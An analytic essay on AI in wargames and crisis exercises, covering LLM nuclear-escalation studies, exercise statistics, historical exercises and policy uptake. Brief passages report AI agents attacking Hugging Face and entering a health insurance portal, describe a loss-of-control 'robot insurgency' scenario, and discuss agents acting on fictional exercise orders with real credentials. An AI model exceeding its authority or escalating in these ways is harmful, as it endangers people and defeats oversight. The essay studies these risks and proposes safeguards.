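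However, a fixed list of moves that includes nuclear options does not make nuclear use inevitable. Only one of Payne's games had no nuclear use. In it, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns on the same 30-move ladder and never went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one side was slowly losing territory. Schneider's human teams also chose from a fixed list, and few of them used nuclear weapons.

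| Study | Aims given to the players | Moves | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | National goals, some in conflict | 27 actions | At most about 0.2% of actions by finished models |
| Payne | Roles and stakes, sometimes with a deadline | 30 actions | 20 of 21 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a named state in one decision | 5 options | At most 1.9% of answers |
| War on the Rocks, first two versions | None | Free | None in combat |
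| War on the Rocks, third version | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Free | Yes |

The objective looks like the strongest single influence, because it is the only one that anyone has changed within one game and then seen nuclear use. But the studies also differ in many other ways, including the models they used, so comparing them cannot replace an experiment.

### An experiment that would separate them

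Testing the three explanations would require changing three things independently. Some games would give Red no set aim, while others would tell it to settle the dispute on its terms. Players would write their own moves in some games and choose from a menu in others. The training text is harder to vary because outsiders cannot retrain a company's closed model. They could instead take an open-weight model, train one copy further on detailed histories of crises that ended in negotiation, and train another on the same amount of unrelated text. With two versions of each factor, there would be eight combinations.

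If the objective is responsible, games in which Red has orders to win should turn nuclear much more often with either copy and either kind of move. If the menu is responsible, it should raise nuclear use even when Red has no set aim. If the training text is responsible, the copy trained on text about negotiations should show more restraint in every condition. The factors might also interact. For example, a menu may raise nuclear use only when Red has orders to win, and a design would need to include all eight combinations to reveal that.

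One hundred games of each combination should be enough to detect a large effect, since a conventional test needs about 93 games in each group to reliably detect a fall in nuclear use from 70 to 50 percent. Eight hundred games of Payne's length would require about 25,000 decisions, far fewer than the 380,000 answers Jensen and colleagues collected, though each decision in a game takes much more text.

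The researchers could build the menu from moves that models invented in earlier games without one, so that both groups had similar options and differed only in whether they saw a list. People who don't know which version they are reading should decide what counts as nuclear use. A separate experiment should test deadlines, given their effect on GPT-5.2.

More games with one model would clarify its tendencies but would not show whether they are unusual. To find that out, the researchers would need to repeat the two changes that require no retraining, using models from several developers and at least some human teams. The human teams would be the slow and expensive part, but without them the researchers could not tell whether the models were more dangerous than the people they might advise.

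### Drawing policy from simulated crises

Some analysts already use models to explore real policy choices. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, had GPT-5.1 generate simulations based on Azure Dragon, a tabletop exercise with human players. It compared a baseline with scenarios in which the United States expanded its nuclear forces or used nuclear weapons first, and one in which China struck Guam. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, defends this sort of work, arguing that abstract contests between models reveal little about real escalation and that concrete scenarios informed by human exercises are a better way to explore strategy.

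Concrete detail does not correct a model's tendencies, though it makes a scenario easier for planners to use. In the border crisis, one sentence of instruction determined whether the game ended in a settlement or nuclear war. If the world with a larger American arsenal turns out safer in such a simulation, the reason might be the arsenal or the wording of the prompt. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) is more careful because it studies how models respond to the structure of a conflict without claiming that they mirror human leaders. It is safer for governments to use these simulations to produce ideas that human players then test.

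### AI inside military exercises

Armed forces mostly use AI to support exercises with human participants. By July 2023, the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Rivera and colleagues.

The US Marine Corps has since announced a "Mindgame" tournament, in which people play against an AI opponent in battles with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. It is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). Military personnel, civilian government staff and defence contractors could apply to play online through Marine Corps University.

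The opponent, from a company called Strategy Robot, uses game theory to generate and compare courses of action. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it is a language model, so Payne's findings are little help in predicting how it will behave. It may have a different fault, being very good at winning the simulation in ways that would not work in a real battle. After a game, players can question a language model about their play to find their mistakes. This modest use is probably a good one, because players can check the model's comments against the record of the game.

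The tournament could produce better evidence than Red Kraken did, since many people will face the same opponent over four months. The organisers could learn which mistakes are common and whether players improve. They would learn less about escalation, because prizes for the top performers give players little reason to avoid a fight.

Other projects use AI to plan operations or write exercises. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes two of them. The US Army reported on 20 October 2026 that its III Armored Corps had tested new AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners. At a NATO scripting event in September, staff from several countries used an AI-enabled system to write and coordinate exercise material. In October, NATO also finished STEADFAST DUEL 2026, a simulated defence of the alliance with about 8,000 participants from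 all 32 members.

An exercise on that scale needs many consistent fictional reports, messages and news stories, which people spend months writing. AI could shorten this work and let organisers revise the story when players do something unexpected, which would ease the problem of the fixed second turn in RAND's format. It would also fill military networks with realistic reports of invented events.

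### A recorded attack on 9 November 1979

Fictional reports have entered real channels before. On 9 November 1979, someone at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, mistakenly let a recording of a simulated missile attack go out beyond the headquarters. It looked to the recipients like a real warning, and American air-defence aircraft took off.

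Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review, which cites an American diplomatic account from the time. Commanders recalled the aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons. No strategic nuclear unit had raised its alert level.

The scenario did no harm until it left the exercise system and reached people who could not tell it was an exercise. The harm ended when they compared the warning with other evidence. Six minutes was quick, but it is also a large part of the time leaders would have to respond to a real missile attack.

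AI could make the same error harder to catch. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical multinational exercise that includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the report of the strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. The words "exercise only" disappear along the way. The officer at the end of this chain sees three documents that agree because they all derive from the same fictional strike.

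Agreement between documents is reassuring only if they have separate sources. If each of three independent reports has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that all three are false is one in a thousand, but if two of them are copies of the first, it is one in ten. NORAD's staff had one false warning to check against everything else they could see. An officer who searches a database full of AI-written summaries may find several apparent confirmations of a false warning before anything that contradicts it.

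Connected tools create a more direct danger. Exercise injects often take the form of orders or urgent requests because they are meant to make someone act. An AI agent that reads one may also act on it, and if the agent has working credentials for a real system, its actions will affect that system. OpenAI's agents crossed a similar boundary when they attacked Hugging Face. Neither the Army nor NATO reported such a breach in its exercises.

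Eurasia Review proposes three safeguards. Every fictional report should carry a label showing its origin, which should remain when the report is summarised, exported or transferred between countries. AI agents in an exercise should have credentials that expire and do not work on operational systems. The organisers should also test these protections by removing a label or sending a fictional order towards a protected system, then recording what stops the report or order. This test is the most valuable safeguard because it would show whether the other two work.

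An adversary who sees only military movements cannot see the labels inside the alliance's networks that mark them as an exercise. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual precautions, and a later American intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared a real attack. If an AI planning system had treated those precautions as preparations for war and recommended a stronger posture, the exercise would have begun to cause the crisis it was meant to rehearse. A commander can interrupt that sequence by telling the other side about the exercise beforehand and by asking, before responding to any unusual movement, whether the exercise might have caused it.

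## How far the findings of exercises can be trusted

Accounts of exercises often conflate three claims that need very different evidence. The most modest is that a problem can arise, for example that a committee may not know how to shut down infected robots. A discussion exercise is good evidence for this kind of claim. A stronger claim is that officials would usually act in a certain way, which takes many controlled runs to show. The strongest is that the crisis in the scenario is likely, which no number of runs can show.

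### What a few runs can show

One case is enough to show that something can happen. Only one of RAND's four Robot Insurgency groups pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, but anyone can follow the reasoning, and it would be no sounder if all four groups had offered it. Organisers can also check many such claims outside the exercise. For example, if players believe that no agency keeps a list of connected machines, organisers can ask the agencies whether that is true.

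Running an exercise a few times is also quite a good way to find problems. If 30 percent of groups would notice a particular gap, the chance that at least one of four groups notices it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. With ten groups, it is 97 percent.

Claims about behaviour need more evidence. Girven calls the exercises "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI policy. Nobody can observe cabinets handling a real AGI crisis, so games may be the only way to collect such evidence. Andrew Reddie, a political scientist who designs wargames, told AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that some important questions about international security have no observational data. But a small set of discussions is not representative just because nothing better is available.

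Crisis exercises cannot show how likely a crisis is, because they begin after it has started. The players in Viral Uplift would have had the same discussion whether the yearly chance of an AI-made pandemic was one in ten or one in ten thousand. Only AI research and real incidents could support the claim by Cass-Beggs and da Mota that their scenarios are becoming more plausible. A similar crisis soon after an exercise does not make the exercise a forecast. The US government's Crimson Contagion exercise rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2019, shortly before COVID-19, but Clade X had rehearsed a different pandemic the year before.

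Exercises can still help estimate how likely a war is. The chance of a war over Taiwan, for example, is roughly the chance of a serious crisis multiplied by the chance that leaders escalate once they are in one. A large, well-designed wargame can provide some evidence about how leaders escalate, but not about how likely a crisis is.

### What agreement between groups is worth

Smith and colleagues usually report how many groups raised a point, so readers can work out how much the agreement means. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing. If RAND repeated the scenario endlessly with new players from the same pool, and 40 percent of groups asked for the channel, the chance that the first four would all ask would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent. This is close to the 2.5 percent that a 95 percent interval leaves out at each end, so four out of four is compatible with a true rate as low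 as 40 percent.

| Groups that raised a point | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1% to 81% |
| 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |
| 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| 6 of 6 | 54% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |

Even if all ten Viral Uplift groups had asked for better disease surveillance, almost a third of similar groups might not. RAND would need the same answer in about 35 runs in a row to be reasonably confident that at least 90 percent of similar groups would give it.

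These intervals also assume that the runs are independent, but RAND's runs share a scenario, an organiser, a facilitation style and a network of invitees. The designers also changed the scenario and the courses of action slightly as they learned from earlier sessions, so the first group indirectly influenced the fourth. Revising an exercise probably improves the discussion, but it makes agreement between the runs less informative.

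Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If n runs have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ρ at 0.2, ten runs carry about as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and the lower limit for a unanimous result falls from 69 to roughly 36 percent. Nobody has measured ρ for these exercises, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly correlation reduces the information.

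Repeating an exercise would not remove a bias that every run shares. War on the Rocks compares this to a butcher resting a thumb on the scale, where weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong weight. If the wording of the Robot Insurgency briefing nudges players towards suspecting China, players will suspect China too often however many groups take part.

The sample size also depends on how general the claim is. Shamir and colleagues found that six issues dominated all three of their European sessions, which is useful evidence about how senior officials respond to FlowGPT. But all three sessions used the same crisis, so they count as only one example for a claim about AI-enabled cyber crises in general. RAND plans to look for trends across its scenarios. For that purpose, the nine scenarios it had used by October 2025 would be a sample of nine, regardless of how many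 times it had run each one.

### Who filled the seats

The strength of a claim about what officials would do also depends on how many of the players were officials. In Robot Insurgency, about a third of the players were current or former officials, and their numbers varied widely across the four runs. RAND calls the most senior officials, such as former deputy secretaries, "principals".

| Run | Government principals | Government staff | Analysts | Officials' share |
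|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 14% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 23% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 7 | 10 | 33 | 34% |

In the first three runs, officials held only 6 of 39 seats, and most members of the simulated Principals Committee were policy researchers. An analyst playing the Treasury Secretary may know a lot about AI but has probably never had to defend a decision to Congress or rely on a department to carry it out.

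The fourth run is therefore the best evidence of how officials behave, but it is only one run. Comparing it with the others would not settle much, because any difference in behavior might come from the choice of players or from changes the designers had made by then. RAND could make such comparisons more informative by recruiting several all-official and several all-analyst groups and giving them identical material. The results could show, for instance, whether the groups that worry about vigilantes are the ones with experience of governing.

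RAND's recruitment rules explain some of the imbalance. The team needed at least ten players per session and chose dates when enough people with a mixture of backgrounds were available. This favored analysts, who are easier to schedule than deputy secretaries. The team also chose analysts for their familiarity with AI and its security implications, which made the discussion better informed but the group less like a typical committee. Schneider and colleagues' cyber experiment had the same difficulty on a larger scale, as only 27 percent of its 580 players had government experience.

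### Fictional danger and free requests

Critics can object that RAND's scenario presupposes the danger. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into" loss of control because people often describe the potential risk as very large, although it is unclear how it might appear. Since the scenario assumes loss of control, the exercise is not evidence that AI agents will rebel. The objection matters much less for findings about how officials respond, just as a fire drill can test an evacuation without showing that a fire is likely. But officials who meet a rogue AI every time they play may learn to expect one. RAND could give some groups a second turn in which the cause turns out to be a faulty software update, and count how many had already committed to war.

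The stakes are also unreal, since no player in Washington will lose an election or a relative because of what the committee recommends. According to War on the Rocks, games also give players a strong bias towards action, unlike real life. People who have given up an afternoon to play want to act, whereas a real committee can ask for more information and meet again the next day. An exercise may therefore overstate how often leaders would attack or shut things down.

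Because players face no real stakes, the frequency of nuclear use in a game is a poor guide to its frequency in a real war. Comparisons between groups are less vulnerable to this problem. If the lack of real stakes makes every team bolder by about the same amount, the difference between a team with a cyber weapon and a team without one may still be about right. But the difference could mislead too, if players who risk nothing are especially tempted by new weapons.

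RAND's format puts no price on requests, and players made many of them. The Robot Insurgency account lists seven main capabilities and five playbooks, and Smith and colleagues say that the list is not exhaustive. It is a reasonable list of ideas to investigate after eight hours of play, but it is weak evidence that the government should buy any of them, because no player had to choose between secure communications and backup systems for hospitals. Players in Viral Uplift did at least rank surveillance first. Organisers could go further by giving each committee 100 points to spend and assigning a rough cost to every item. Players who wanted physical shutdown switches would then have to decide which other protection to give up.

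### Notetakers, institutes and donors

A notetaker and several analysts turn the players' conversation into the published finding, and in Robot Insurgency they decided which judgements had mattered most. Another analyst might have taken a remark they interpreted as a request to be a complaint or a joke. In slides on the method, Reddie (2024) lists reliance on rapporteurs among its weaknesses, along with data that organisers collect incidentally and do not share.

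With little extra work, organisers could have two people classify the same notes separately, without knowing which capabilities the institute already favours, and publish how often they agreed. Organisers could also ask each player to write down a recommendation before and after the discussion. The written answers would reveal disagreements that players were too polite to voice, and show how far the facilitator or the most senior person changed people's minds.

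Reddie's list also includes sponsorship bias. Eight donors made or recommended gifts that paid for part of Robot Insurgency: Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Jaan Tallinn, Founders Pledge, DALHAP Investments, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse and Ergo Impact. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Its researchers started the project themselves, and peer reviewers read the report. There is no sign that anyone altered a result.

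Donors can affect what the public learns without changing any findings. If people who worry about catastrophic AI fund a centre on AGI, the centre will run more exercises about AGI than about, say, faulty software in welfare offices. Even though each report is honest, a minister who reads them all may conclude that rogue agents are the main problem.

Organisers and players also have an interest in what exercises find. After Red Kraken, CSIS's first request to Congress was to fund more games with AI agents. Breaking Defense reported that executives from 14 technology companies played alongside US Cyber Command in the US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0. In the scenario, an adversary's AI attacked Army networks at a speed that human defenders arguably couldn't match. An executive whose company sells automated defences would have a reason to find that the Army needs them. But that executive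 may also know better than any other player what those defences can do, so excluding companies would make the game worse.

The best protection against an organiser's bias is for institutes with different funders and opinions to run the same scenario, so that readers can see how much the organiser matters. In two published games, RAND, which has several donors concerned about catastrophic risk, explored an AI revolt, while CSIS, with Pentagon money, advised people to stop worrying about Skynet. The games' messages differed, but so did their scenarios and players, so the contrast is not firm evidence about either institute's funders.

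### Millennium Challenge 2002

A much larger exercise shows what can happen when the organisers have a stake in the result. In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command tested "rapid decisive operations", its own concept for winning wars quickly, in an experiment required by Congress. The exercise involved more than 13,500 people at 25 locations, combined live manoeuvres with computer simulation, and cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The scenario was a war in 2007 between the American side, called Blue, and Red, a fictional adversary in the Gulf whose forces were commanded by Paul Van Riper, a Marine general.

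Blue gave Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July and rejected Red's offers to talk, so Van Riper struck first. Using commercial ships and other unconventional means, his forces defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes. He recorded what followed in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report he completed within days of the exercise.

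A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed Blue's losses and found that they included several major warships. The exercise's control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. It had reached that number by working backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue. A fault in the simulation did prevent Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles, but when the officer removed every hit from such missiles, his count fell by only one ship.

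More interventions followed:

- Red could not start major attacks at night, because the organisers lacked staff for 24-hour play. They changed the night rules twice in the first days, and one version let Blue start ground combat but not Red.
- On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders to Red's forces through Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing him. One set told air-defence units to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes.
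- The director refused to let Red use chemical weapons against an invasion, although Van Riper believed that his assigned character would have done so.
- When Blue could not gather enough troops to attack four disputed islands, the control group had Red surrender two of them.
- Blue could not find the Red commander in the simulation, so the organisers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

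Van Riper concluded that after 29 July Blue no longer faced an enemy who could win. U.S. Joint Forces Command nevertheless called the experiment "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date" in its final report.

The account comes from the man who lost control of his own side. He calls his ratings subjective, but he distinguished between faults, judging that some, such as one-sided news reports, had only a minor effect on the test. Several interventions also had practical reasons. Real paratroopers and vehicles had to move on fixed dates, and the simulation shared computers with working military systems. Stopping after a few days because the fleet had sunk would have wasted months of preparation.

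The organisers could have refloated the fleet and still reported honestly. If Blue loses in ten minutes, they can record the defeat as a finding, announce a reset and continue the training. But they could not reasonably treat the scripted days as evidence for the concept. Van Riper wrote that it was hard to see how any scripted event could be used to assess it, and Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) calls the exercise "corrupted".

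Outsiders had to wait years to judge for themselves. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive requested Van Riper's report in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agencies had reviewed it.

The AI exercises have mostly avoided this conflict of interest, because RAND's players are not testing a plan that RAND has to defend. That will change once governments write playbooks and test them. The agency that wrote a playbook should not also control the adversary, decide the outcomes and write the only public account of the test. A report on such a test should list every time the organisers overruled a player or a result.

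### Wargames as experiments

*Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) proposed using new technology to make wargames a source of scientific data. The resulting programme borrows its rules from laboratory experiments, and *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) sets out five of them. Comparing these rules with RAND's Robot Insurgency shows how far an exploratory exercise is from an experiment, though RAND did not claim to be running one.

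| Rule | What it requires | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Chance decides which version of the game each player gets | One version at a time, so no random assignment |
| Replicability | Others can repeat the game under the same conditions | Four runs, with small changes between them |
| Control | Organisers change one factor and hold the rest constant | Changes served to sharpen the discussion |
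| Instrumentation | The game records behaviour with as little interpretation as possible | A notetaker summarises speech |
| Neutrality | Players have options that fit the hypothesis and options that do not, and little contact with the experimenter | A facilitator leads the discussion of prepared options |

Letchford and colleagues built the game SIGNAL to test whether specialised nuclear weapons, such as precise low-yield ones, make nuclear use more likely. Three fictional countries share a map, and players choose economic, military and diplomatic actions and can make whatever treaties they like. The researchers vary which weapons are available and compare how often players use nuclear weapons. Because the rules fix the costs and effects of each action, an umpire's mood or opinion cannot affect the result. The online version logs every move and chat message, whereas the board version relies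 partly on rapporteurs, who miss some of what players say.

Thousands of people around the world have completed hundreds of games. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues suggest using data from such games to build and check computer models of conflict, because real crises are complicated and too few to calibrate a model well.

Letchford and colleagues had to keep their game, SIGNAL, simple enough to identify causes, and they say that it lacks the realism of a tactical wargame and the contact with policymakers of a seminar. SIGNAL can reliably show what its players do in an abstract world, and RAND's exercises can show what a few well-placed people say about a world much like ours, but neither finding automatically applies to a president in a crisis. It therefore makes sense to use the two methods in sequence. For example, a seminar with officials can suggest that leaders become more aggressive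 when they are unsure who is responsible for an attack. An experiment can then test the idea on hundreds of people, and further exercises with a smaller number of groups of officials can show whether the effect persists among them.

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks found that the organisers of most games described as analytic had not properly tested statistical significance, allowed for bias or run enough control games, mainly because human players are expensive. Language models would be cheaper, but whether they can stand in for people is disputed. Secrecy also slows progress. Reddie notes that organisers often treat their designs as intellectual property, which prevents anyone else from repeating the game.

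### Supplying what the players asked for

Smith and colleagues plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with capabilities the players wanted, such as rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure, already in place. If the reruns are designed as an experiment, they could test whether those capabilities help.

RAND would assign groups at random to the original scenario or to one with the new capability, and choose beforehand which outcome to measure. Suppose that 80 percent of committees without rapid attribution recommend mobilising against China in the first turn, and that the capability cuts this to 40 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting even an effect this large, RAND would need about 23 groups in each condition. Answering one question about one capability would therefore take 46 runs and about 600 players. The series had reached only 52 runs by October 2025, but RAND has since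 claimed hundreds, so it could do enough runs if it concentrated on fewer questions.

The capability supplied to players should sometimes fail, because real investigators make mistakes and an attribution team that is always right would be certain to help. If RAND gave some groups a report naming the wrong culprit with high confidence, it could see whether players asked how reliable the report was before acting on it.

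Because the second turn is currently fixed, the reruns could show how a new capability changes what players advise, but not how it changes what happens to the country. To test whether a shutdown switch limits the damage, someone must decide how well the switch works, and the result will depend on that assumption. Organisers could give the switch a 90 percent chance of working in some games and 50 percent in others, then report whether the committee's best choice changes.

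Consultants who run corporate exercises already advise clients to define success in advance. One company Hurley quotes suggests measures such as response time and whether staff alerted the right people. RAND could likewise state, before the first rerun, what result would lead it to remove a capability from its list.

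## How findings reach plans, doctrine and law

Sound findings do not always change policy. The players in Robot Insurgency could ask for a back channel to Beijing, but only a government can open one, and it may do so for other reasons. Linking a policy to an exercise therefore requires documents, and few exist for the AI exercises. Two older American exercises are much better documented. Reform followed one of them, while the weaknesses identified in the other were still present when a pandemic struck.

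### Routes from an exercise to a policy

The most orderly way to act on findings is through the improvement plan that FEMA's procedures attach to an exercise. The plan works best if each agency controls the money and legal powers it needs to make its corrections. A playbook reaches more people, because those who never attended the exercise can follow it, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

Players can also take lessons back to their own jobs. This may be the most common route, and it is the hardest to trace, because an official who changes a contact list after an exercise seldom records why. The lesson may also be lost when the person leaves. Michael McCaul came away from Red Kraken convinced that Taiwan was unprepared, but he did not seek re-election in 2026 and leaves Congress in January.

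Researchers can take their conclusions to legislators. In his March 2025 testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) urged a Senate subcommittee to make sure the government had plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead. RAND has run exercises on both, but he mentioned none of them. He notes in the written version that the testimony draws on a paper he had drafted with Joel Predd, who later co-wrote the account of Two Moonshots. The testimony and the games probably grew out of the same ideas, so even if Congress took the advice, it would be hard to tell whether the testimony or the games had persuaded it.

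Armed forces can act on an exercise's findings faster than legislatures can. A defence secretary can sign a directive that binds the whole department without waiting for a vote, though a successor can cancel it just as quickly.

Most policies have several causes, and exercise organisers like to claim credit for them. The best evidence that an exercise caused a policy is a written statement saying so from the body that adopted the policy, preferably made before anyone knew how the policy would turn out. Without one, a match between the policy and what players asked for may be a coincidence.

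### Eligible Receiver 1997

In June 1997, a team of National Security Agency hackers attacked US military networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. They played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies, according to *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018). The scenario also included hostage-taking and a ship hijacking, but the computer attacks had the lasting effect. Using off-the-shelf equipment, the team got into Defense Department systems and seriously degraded military command and control. One of its leaders said that the defenders were on the run by the third day, and that his team had used only about 30 percent of what it could have.

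A Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing lists the Pentagon's command centre and Pacific Command among the priority targets. The attackers changed and removed data, interrupted email and disrupted telephone service. The defenders also struggled to decide whether they faced a crime for the police or an attack for the military.

A real intrusion, code-named Solar Sunrise, followed in early 1998. Investigators first suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) partly credits both events for what came next. The exercise had raised problems of coordination and legal authority, which the intrusion confirmed.

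*Bullet Background Paper on Computer Network Defense-Joint Task Force (CND-JTF)*, by an Air Force captain named Healey, likewise cited both as proof that the Pentagon's response lacked central control. In August 1998 the Joint Chiefs chose to create a task force with authority to direct the defence of all the department's networks, rather than expand an existing centre in San Antonio. The defence secretary signed its charter on 4 December 1998, about 18 months after the exercise, according to the US Air Force's *JTF Computer Network Defense*.

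The task force's design followed the exercise's findings quite closely. Route Fifty's *Cybervillains come under fire* (1999) describes a staff of 24 with its own lawyer, a cell of criminal investigators and a link to the FBI, so that soldiers and police could examine the same intrusion together. The Navy objected to giving the task force automatic authority over the systems of a unit under attack, and to having Air Force officers fill both top posts. The chiefs settled the second complaint by planning to divide the posts between services.

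John Campbell, the Air Force general who commanded the task force, said it had grown out of Eligible Receiver, according to Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999). He was well placed to understand the problem because his directorate on the Joint Staff had included the cell that previously handled major cyber incidents. After several reorganisations, the task force became part of US Cyber Command.

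This is strong evidence of a causal link, since officials named the exercise while they were still building the organisation. But Martelle slightly overstates the link in writing that the exercise led "directly" to what became Cyber Command. Several months passed between the exercise and Solar Sunrise without a new command, and the chiefs acted only after intruders had confirmed the weakness.

### Crimson Contagion 2019

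Crimson Contagion was a much larger exercise. From 13 to 16 August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) led 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and many local health bodies through a simulated outbreak of a new avian influenza. Two tabletop exercises and a seminar earlier that year helped prepare for it.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that HHS was supposed to lead the federal response but had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments. The law on federal disaster relief did not define an influenza pandemic as a major disaster, so the main relief fund would probably be unavailable. HHS estimated that it would immediately need more than $10 billion in new money for vaccines and other supplies. The country could not make enough masks, needles or syringes, and officials did not know whether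 they could use the Defense Production Act to make companies produce more.

Many smaller problems had the same cause. States did not know which agency should receive their equipment requests and had no standard form for them, so they wrote essays. When nobody acknowledged a request, they sent it again, which created more confusion. HHS and FEMA used different information systems and both sent briefings to the White House, so officials were unsure which briefings were authoritative.

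Robert Kadlec, the senior HHS official who directed the exercise, signed the cover letter on 9 December 2019 and asked readers to write the solutions into policies, plans and procedures. On 30 December, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of the outbreak that became the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2022). HHS officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had been too busy with the pandemic to address the findings, and FEMA officials said much the same.

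Earlier exercises had found similar problems. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counts 74 biological exercises involving more than one federal agency between 2009 and 2019. In a sample of 19 after-action reports on exercises and real incidents, auditors found 155 problems that affected several agencies. About two thirds of these concerned coordination (54) or information (52). The sample was not representative, and the auditors did not check whether agencies had fixed each problem, but the same types recurred throughout the decade.

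GAO obtained detailed documentation on only 42 of the 74 exercises. For others, an agency had never written a report, could not find it, or did not know who was allowed to release it. No group routinely compared results across agencies, so each agency could mistake a common problem for a local one.

Improvement plans did sometimes lead to changes. The 2017 revision of the federal plan for biological incidents drew on exercises about anthrax and SARS, and Department of Homeland Security officials told auditors that preparedness had steadily improved since 2009. But the changes were mainly to documents. In March 2020 officials had to adapt the pandemic plan again, adding a White House task force and alternative arrangements depending on whether HHS or FEMA was in the lead. Which agency would lead had been unclear during the Crimson Contagion exercise.

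GAO's audit made 16 recommendations, including regular monitoring of exercise results to find patterns. GAO has since closed all 16 as "no longer valid", because the steering committee and coordination team meant to carry them out ceased to exist under the 2022 biodefence strategy, and the White House took over the work. The audit had described the same problem of recommendations outlasting the bodies responsible for them.

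### Why the results differed

The Pentagon took 18 months after Eligible Receiver to create a task force, while HHS had only four and a half months between its exercise and the first news from Wuhan. HHS would have been unprepared even at the Pentagon's speed, so comparing how quickly they acted is less useful than comparing what each exercise required and what happened next.

| | Eligible Receiver | Crimson Contagion |
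|---|---|---|
| Evidence of weakness | Hackers entered working military networks | Officials could not establish who was in charge or who would pay |
| Main remedy | A task force with 24 staff | Over $10 billion in ready funds, clearer powers and domestic factories |
| Who could approve it | The defense secretary | The president, Congress and several departments |
| Next real event | A limited intrusion in early 1998 | A pandemic |
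| Result | Task force chartered after 18 months | Little action before the pandemic |

Authority over the remedy probably mattered most. The defense secretary could overrule the Navy, but HHS could not appropriate its own funding or command FEMA. Kadlec had learned the lessons in person and was still in office when the pandemic began, which suggests that informed players are of limited use without that authority. The size of the remedy mattered too, since finding 24 people is much easier than finding $10 billion for an emergency that may not come for decades.

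The real events also had opposite effects on reform. Solar Sunrise alarmed the Pentagon but was small enough to leave it free to reorganise. COVID-19 proved HHS right but occupied the people who should have made the corrections. Two cases are too few to establish how much each factor contributed, but they suggest that a limited incident soon after an exercise, like the one involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026, offers the best opportunity for reform.

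### CISA's playbook for AI incidents

The clearest AI case began before that incident. CISA held its first exercise at Microsoft's offices, and Scale AI hosted the second, about an attack on financial services, in San Francisco. CISA then announced in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* that it would put the lessons of both into a playbook. When the playbook was published, CISA credited about 150 specialists from the two exercises with shaping it. That claim is more credible because CISA had announced its plan beforehand, but it doesn't show which passages came from the players.

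In its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published on 14 January 2025, CISA asks companies that make or use AI to report incidents and vulnerabilities "early and often". A checklist covers what happened, how it was detected, and which AI systems and users it affected. The playbook also explains what CISA may do with a report, so that companies can judge what will follow if they report a problem.

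Everything in CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook is voluntary, so a company that found its agent inside a foreign health insurance portal could keep quiet without breaching it. The playbook also excludes safety risks to human life, health, property or the environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, companies could use the playbook to share details of how the agents got into the vehicles, but it would offer no guidance on protecting people from being hit by them.

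The exercises may have built trust between companies and officials, which a document cannot do. Eric Wenger of Cisco told Axios that companies could look officials "in the eye" and judge whether they would use company information as expected. That trust depends on the particular people involved, and many of them soon left. Axios was already reporting in January 2025 that the future of CISA's partnership with companies was unclear, and the agency lost about a third of its staff that year.

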